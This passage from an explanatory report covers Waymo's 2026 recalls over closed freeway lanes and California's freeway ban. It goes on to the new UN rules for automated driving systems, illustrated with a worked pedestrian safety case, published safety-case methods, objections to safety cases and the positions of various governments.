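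A second recall followed a similar course in 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April, one on the 11th and five on the 19th. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars identify closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

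Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 systems in June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow the car if it might already be inside one. Waymo also let remote agents do more to help a car that had entered a closure, so the fix relied partly on the kind of human help that had failed in Austin in January. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

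Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo recorded eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo released an update on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. On 9 November, three more cars drove into lanes closed with cones.

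California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department noted that the latest entries into closed lanes had come after "prior restrictions and corrective actions", as quoted in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide and filed another recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles and two generations of its driving system. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents.

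The freeway incidents also show a weakness in counting clean weeks. The 13 entries in April and May happened within about five weeks. If they had been independent, the probability of three clean weeks afterwards by chance would have been less than 1 in 1,000. But they happened on only three dates, because cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same closure. If each date counts as one event, the probability rises to about 18 per cent. Engineers therefore need to count how many different closures the cars have handled correctly, because a hundred cars passing the same closure provide little more evidence than one.

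Waymo filed a separate recall on the same day over how its cars respond to people directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car was obeying a police officer until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished installing the repair on 6 November. As with the school buses, the car had to keep obeying an instruction after circumstances changed, so a test that ended at the car's first correct response would have missed the fault.

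Waymo had no finished repair for the problem with closed freeway lanes when it filed the recall. Its interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). This narrows the operational design domain and works even though the underlying fault remains. The Austin school district had asked for a similar restriction during school-run hours. It would have prevented violations at those times while Waymo tested its repair, although some passengers would have switched to human drivers, who also pass school buses.

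California will lift its ban when Waymo shows that its corrections work. Until then, Waymo cannot gather evidence from driverless trips on the state's freeways and must rely on other tests, such as simulation and closures staged on a track.

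## The UN regulation on automated driving systems and the safety case

New UN rules for automated driving systems (ADS) will require every manufacturer they cover to show that its vehicles are safe, much as Waymo now must in California. This duty starts before a vehicle goes on the road and lasts as long as the vehicle is in use. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in which governments agree on vehicle standards, adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. The rules contain few tests with a fixed pass mark. Instead, the manufacturer has to argue in a safety case that the whole vehicle is safe enough, and an authority judges the argument.

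### Who is bound, and when

The forum adopted two versions because countries regulate vehicles in two ways. European countries and Japan use type approval, in which an authority assesses a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

UN Regulation No. 185 is the version for type approval, under a 1958 agreement. Countries that apply the Regulation recognise each other's approvals. It covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises the forum's papers. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the parties on 30 July, which started a six-month period for objections. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the Regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or chosen not to apply it yet. UN News' *New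 global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a delay of roughly one month before it takes effect, which conflicts with the UN's legal notice.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States and China. It does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start incorporating some or all of the text into its own law, and to notify the forum in writing if it decides it cannot. Countries may also keep stricter rules.

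### What a manufacturer has to show

A safety management system is a company's procedures for assigning responsibility for safety, looking for hazards, controlling changes and learning from incidents. The rules require one that covers the vehicle's whole life, with regular internal and external audits. Audits can reveal problems that tests of the car cannot. For example, an auditor who asked Uber for review records might have discovered that the company rarely checked its videos of test operators.

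The manufacturer also has to test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and must show that any simulator it relies on is credible. Earlier UN guidance on test methods divides credibility into five properties: capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Engineers can check accuracy by comparing simulated braking distances with those measured on a track. Fitness for purpose is harder to show because it depends partly on whether simulated pedestrians behave like real ones, which few studies of simulators have examined.

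Authorities can also run confirmatory tests. Under proposed accompanying guidance, assessors would choose scenarios based on the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) and safety case, and could test at the edge of the ODD or outside it. Under other proposals summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a manufacturer whose vehicle has a collision during testing should find the root cause and, if the ADS contributed, show before approval that it has dealt with the problem. Under the same proposals, the people who try out the ADS should not all be engineers. That would have ruled out relying on volunteers like those who tested the table-leg robot, most of whom came from robotics.

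Once the vehicle is in use, the manufacturer has to monitor it, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. An onboard recorder must store the data needed for this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists proposed examples of reportable failures, including repeated departures from the driving requirements and remote intervention that differs from what the safety case describes. If manufacturers had to report only collisions, the school-bus violations in Austin would not have been reportable.

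Monitoring can also use measurements that give a warning before anyone is hurt. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the European Commission tested two of these on recordings containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time to a possible collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neither measurement would necessarily flag a car that passes a school bus on an otherwise empty road.

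### Why the rules have few fixed tests

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). An earlier UN rule for automated lane keeping, Regulation No. 157, shows what the alternative looks like. If another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

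*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second and 6 m/s² is the assumed braking. (The other vehicle must also have been visible for a short time beforehand.) For a vehicle travelling 10 m/s slower, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. Any laboratory can test this and get a clear answer.

But the formula covers one manoeuvre, and the new rules have to cover both motorway lorries and robotaxis on city streets. Someone would have to write a formula for every hazard these vehicles might meet, and any hazard left off the list would go untested. The ETSC, a European road safety group, complained that the tests in a draft EU regulation dealt mainly with other vehicles, although the regulation also covered urban driving among pedestrians and cyclists. Manufacturers can also tune a vehicle to tests they know in advance.

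HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British engineering company, advised against prescriptive approval of low-speed automated vehicles for two further reasons: the technology was changing quickly, and there was no standard method for assuring its safety. A safety case would let each developer choose its own method and give regulators a record to examine.

The rules do include general requirements for how the vehicle drives, and some are specific enough to rule out a bad design. For example, Sidley notes that the ADS must try to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. Uber's 2018 software would have broken this requirement, because Uber had decided not to brake hard once a crash had become unavoidable. Other requirements leave far more to judgement, such as the one that the vehicle's driving must not cause a collision.

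### Competent, careful and not unreasonably risky

The Regulation requires an overall level of safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human ...". This is stricter than matching the average driver, which is the benchmark in Waymo's crash comparison. But it is harder to measure, because there is no crash rate for careful drivers alone.

The UN guidance therefore lets each manufacturer explain how it applies the idea. GlobalAutoRegs describes two approaches, neither of which the guidance treats as better. One compares the vehicle with a model of a good driver in the same situations. Waymo has done this with a simulated driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. In a 2022 study of 16 simulated conflicts based on real fatal crashes, the model driver avoided 10 collisions and Waymo's software avoided 12. This difference is too small to show that the software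 is better, but the model driver is a more demanding standard than the average driver.

The other approach is to assess the vehicle's behaviour, much as a driving examiner would. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British consultation paper, the Dutch approval authority is considering a standard based on how well someone must drive to start training as an examiner. British officials have adapted the framework their own examiners use for automated vehicles. A test drive can show whether a car anticipates hazards and gives cyclists room, but it will seldom reveal a fault that appears once in 100,000 miles.

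The British government considered but rejected setting a numerical safety target instead, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Small trials would not produce enough data to show that a vehicle had met the target, and collision figures are available only after the vehicle is on the road. Britain's collision records are also unreliable in some police areas, which makes local comparisons difficult.

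The rules also require the ADS to be free from "unreasonable risk". In the car industry's safety standards, this means a risk that society would judge unacceptable in the circumstances. This requirement adds to the comparison with a human driver, because a vehicle can do well on average and still have an unacceptable fault. A robotaxi fleet with very few crashes would pose an unreasonable risk if its cars routinely drove on with an injured person underneath. However, the term sets no numerical limit, so two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

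### A small safety case for stopping for pedestrians

A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. Take a car driving past a row of parked vans. Its developer claims: "On dry streets with parking lanes, in daylight, the car will not hit a pedestrian who steps out at least 10 metres ahead." The sub-claims and evidence, with invented figures, might be:

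| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car passes anything that could hide a person at no more than 30 km/h | 40,000 such passes in road trials, none of them faster |
| The software reports a pedestrian within 0.2 seconds of her coming into view | 3,000 varied test encounters, with no slower report |
| The car brakes at 7 m/s² or more within 0.3 seconds of the report | 60 track runs with a dummy, all within the limit |

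A car with these delays and brakes stops from 30 km/h in about 9.1 metres, as in the earlier stopping-distance example, so the claim follows if all three sub-claims are true. The speed limit applies to the whole car, the reporting time is essentially a component test, and the braking runs test several parts together.

Suppose a reviewer notices that all 3,000 test encounters involved adults. A child is shorter and may be harder to recognise beside a van. If the software needed 0.5 seconds to report a child, the car would take 11.6 metres to stop and would still be moving at about 17 km/h when it hit a child 10 metres ahead. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater because, if it is correct, the argument fails even though every recorded result is true.

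The developer could answer it by testing with child-sized dummies or by lowering the speed limit beside parked vans to 25 km/h. At that speed, the car would stop in 9.0 metres even with the longer delay. Lowering the limit would make the car safer without improving the detector.

The claim would still have two weaknesses. First, it should include a failure rate, because under the usual assumption of independence, 3,000 encounters without a slow report show only that slow reports happen less than about once in 1,000 encounters. Second, it leaves out anyone who steps out less than 10 metres ahead. At 30 km/h, the car would hit an adult who appeared 5 metres ahead at about 27 km/h. The developer would need to argue separately that this risk is not unreasonable, or reduce the car's speed.

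### Methods for building the argument

The UN rules require a safety case but leave the manufacturer to decide how to build it. Several published methods can help:

| Method | What it covers | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | A whole autonomous product, including its maintenance and the people around it | Addresses a long list of topics, or justifies leaving some out |
| AMLAS | One machine-learned component | Builds an argument in six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it |
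| SACE | A whole autonomous system in its surroundings | Builds an argument in eight stages, from the operating context to verification |
| Waymo's release criteria | A new software release | Reviews the remaining risk and decides whether to release |

UL 4600 is an American standard first published in 2020, with Koopman as its main author. It does not set a pass mark or prescribe a design. Its main strength is exposing omissions, since a developer who works through its lists of hazards and pitfalls is more likely to ask, for example, whether the pedestrian tests included children. It also calls for independent assessment and for indicators that show whether the safety claims still hold after release.

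The University of York published AMLAS in 2021 and SACE in 2022. In the pedestrian example, engineers would use AMLAS for the second sub-claim. They would start with the requirement to report people within 0.2 seconds, then justify their choice of training data, the training and the tests. They would then check that the model behaves as expected once installed in the car. They would use SACE to work out why the requirement is 0.2 seconds and why the car also needs a speed limit near parked vans.

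Waymo published its approval guidelines in 2025. They include criteria such as collision avoidance, predicted collision risk, compliance with road rules, cybersecurity and events seen in the field. These criteria are closer to a working release process than the other three methods, because a company that updates its software every few weeks needs a way to reject a particular version. But Waymo has not published its numerical limits, so outsiders can assess the kinds of evidence it considers but not how much it requires.

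### Objections to safety cases

Leveson argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is, and that analysts should instead try to show that it is unsafe. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft is an example of this danger. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case, completed the year before, had missed the hazard. In an official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption among those who prepared it that the Nimrod was "safe anyway".

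Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one includes a deliberate search for defeaters, and that writing the argument down gives critics something definite to attack. In the pedestrian example, the table does make the missing children easier to notice. But the Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, who did not stop it. The search probably works best when the people doing it have no deadline and get credit for finding problems.

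Manufacturers also write the safety case for their own product, since nobody else knows the system well enough and a regulator that wrote it would be assessing its own work. The more practical concern is whether the assessor knows enough to challenge the manufacturer. Under Regulation No. 185, a manufacturer can seek approval in one country and use it in others. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked whether the Regulation's competence requirements also apply to authorities that receive an approval, and Britain answered that they apply only to those that grant one. One weak authority could therefore approve a system with a poor safety case for use in many countries. The guidance and a series of workshops that began in October 2026 are meant to make assessments more consistent, but they cannot give a small authority machine-learning experts.

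The public will see little of the safety case and reports that manufacturers submit to authorities. Manufacturers can object to wider publication by arguing that it would reveal trade secrets or help attackers. These are fair reasons to withhold source code and some test details, but weaker reasons to withhold the main claims, the amount of evidence behind each and the remaining doubts. Britain will partly remedy this by requiring its transport secretary to publish a yearly assessment of how automated vehicles are performing.

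### Gaps in the first version

The drafters have already listed subjects for the next version, and several match failures seen on the road. One is remote assistance. In Austin, incorrect remote assistance contributed to a school-bus violation. Britain has suggested possible new requirements for what a vehicle does when the remote support it expects does not arrive, but these would not address incorrect support.

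Another is the minimal risk condition. The UN rules call it a "mitigated risk condition", which avoids Koopman's objection to the word "minimal". In September, Britain was still raising questions about how to define it, how to assess its risk and what a vehicle must do after reaching it. The Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman during a manoeuvre meant to reach such a state.

Britain also found that some requirements in the Regulation have no instructions for assessing them, and that some instructions don't correspond to any requirement. Japan has asked for work on end-to-end driving models, because investigators may be unable to find out why one caused a crash. The first version of the Regulation applies to these models too, but a manufacturer will find it harder to break its safety case into sub-claims because the models have no separate stages for those claims to cover.

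A British proposal addresses suppliers that make an ADS for several brands and would like to have it approved once, as a separate unit, instead of repeating the assessment for each vehicle. This would avoid duplicated work, but the proposal warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. It suggests sharing the requirements for safety management while still validating the ADS in each vehicle. That seems right, because the same software may need a longer stopping distance in a heavy van than in a small car, and may have a different view of the road from each.

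### Where governments stand in late 2026

The United States supported the rules, as did the AAMVA (2026), which represents the state agencies that license drivers and register vehicles. But Sidley considers it almost certain that the federal government will not copy the text into its own regulations. Federal law requires US vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and a safety case depends on judgement. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027 on topics that include safety cases, safety management and remote assistance. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February, would expand NHTSA's powers and replace the current mix of state rules. Depending on its final wording, it could limit actions like the one California took against Waymo.

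The European Union has had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They combine listed tests with documents in which the manufacturer shows that the system is free of unreasonable risk, so the UN approach will be familiar to European authorities. The EU also backed the new UN rules.

Britain plans to use the UN Regulation for type approval, but the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires a vehicle to be authorised. To authorise a vehicle, the government must be satisfied that it can drive itself safely and legally on British roads. The June consultation proposed ten principles for that decision. One is that automated vehicles should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users, so a manufacturer could not offset more injuries to pedestrians with fewer to passengers. The government wants to keep the UN's level of safety, partly because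 requiring a higher one could delay vehicles that it expects to reduce casualties.

China told the drafters in January that its national regulation builds on the draft global text but has additional and more detailed provisions. China is not a party to the 1958 agreement, so approval under Regulation No. 185 will not by itself let a manufacturer sell a driverless car there.
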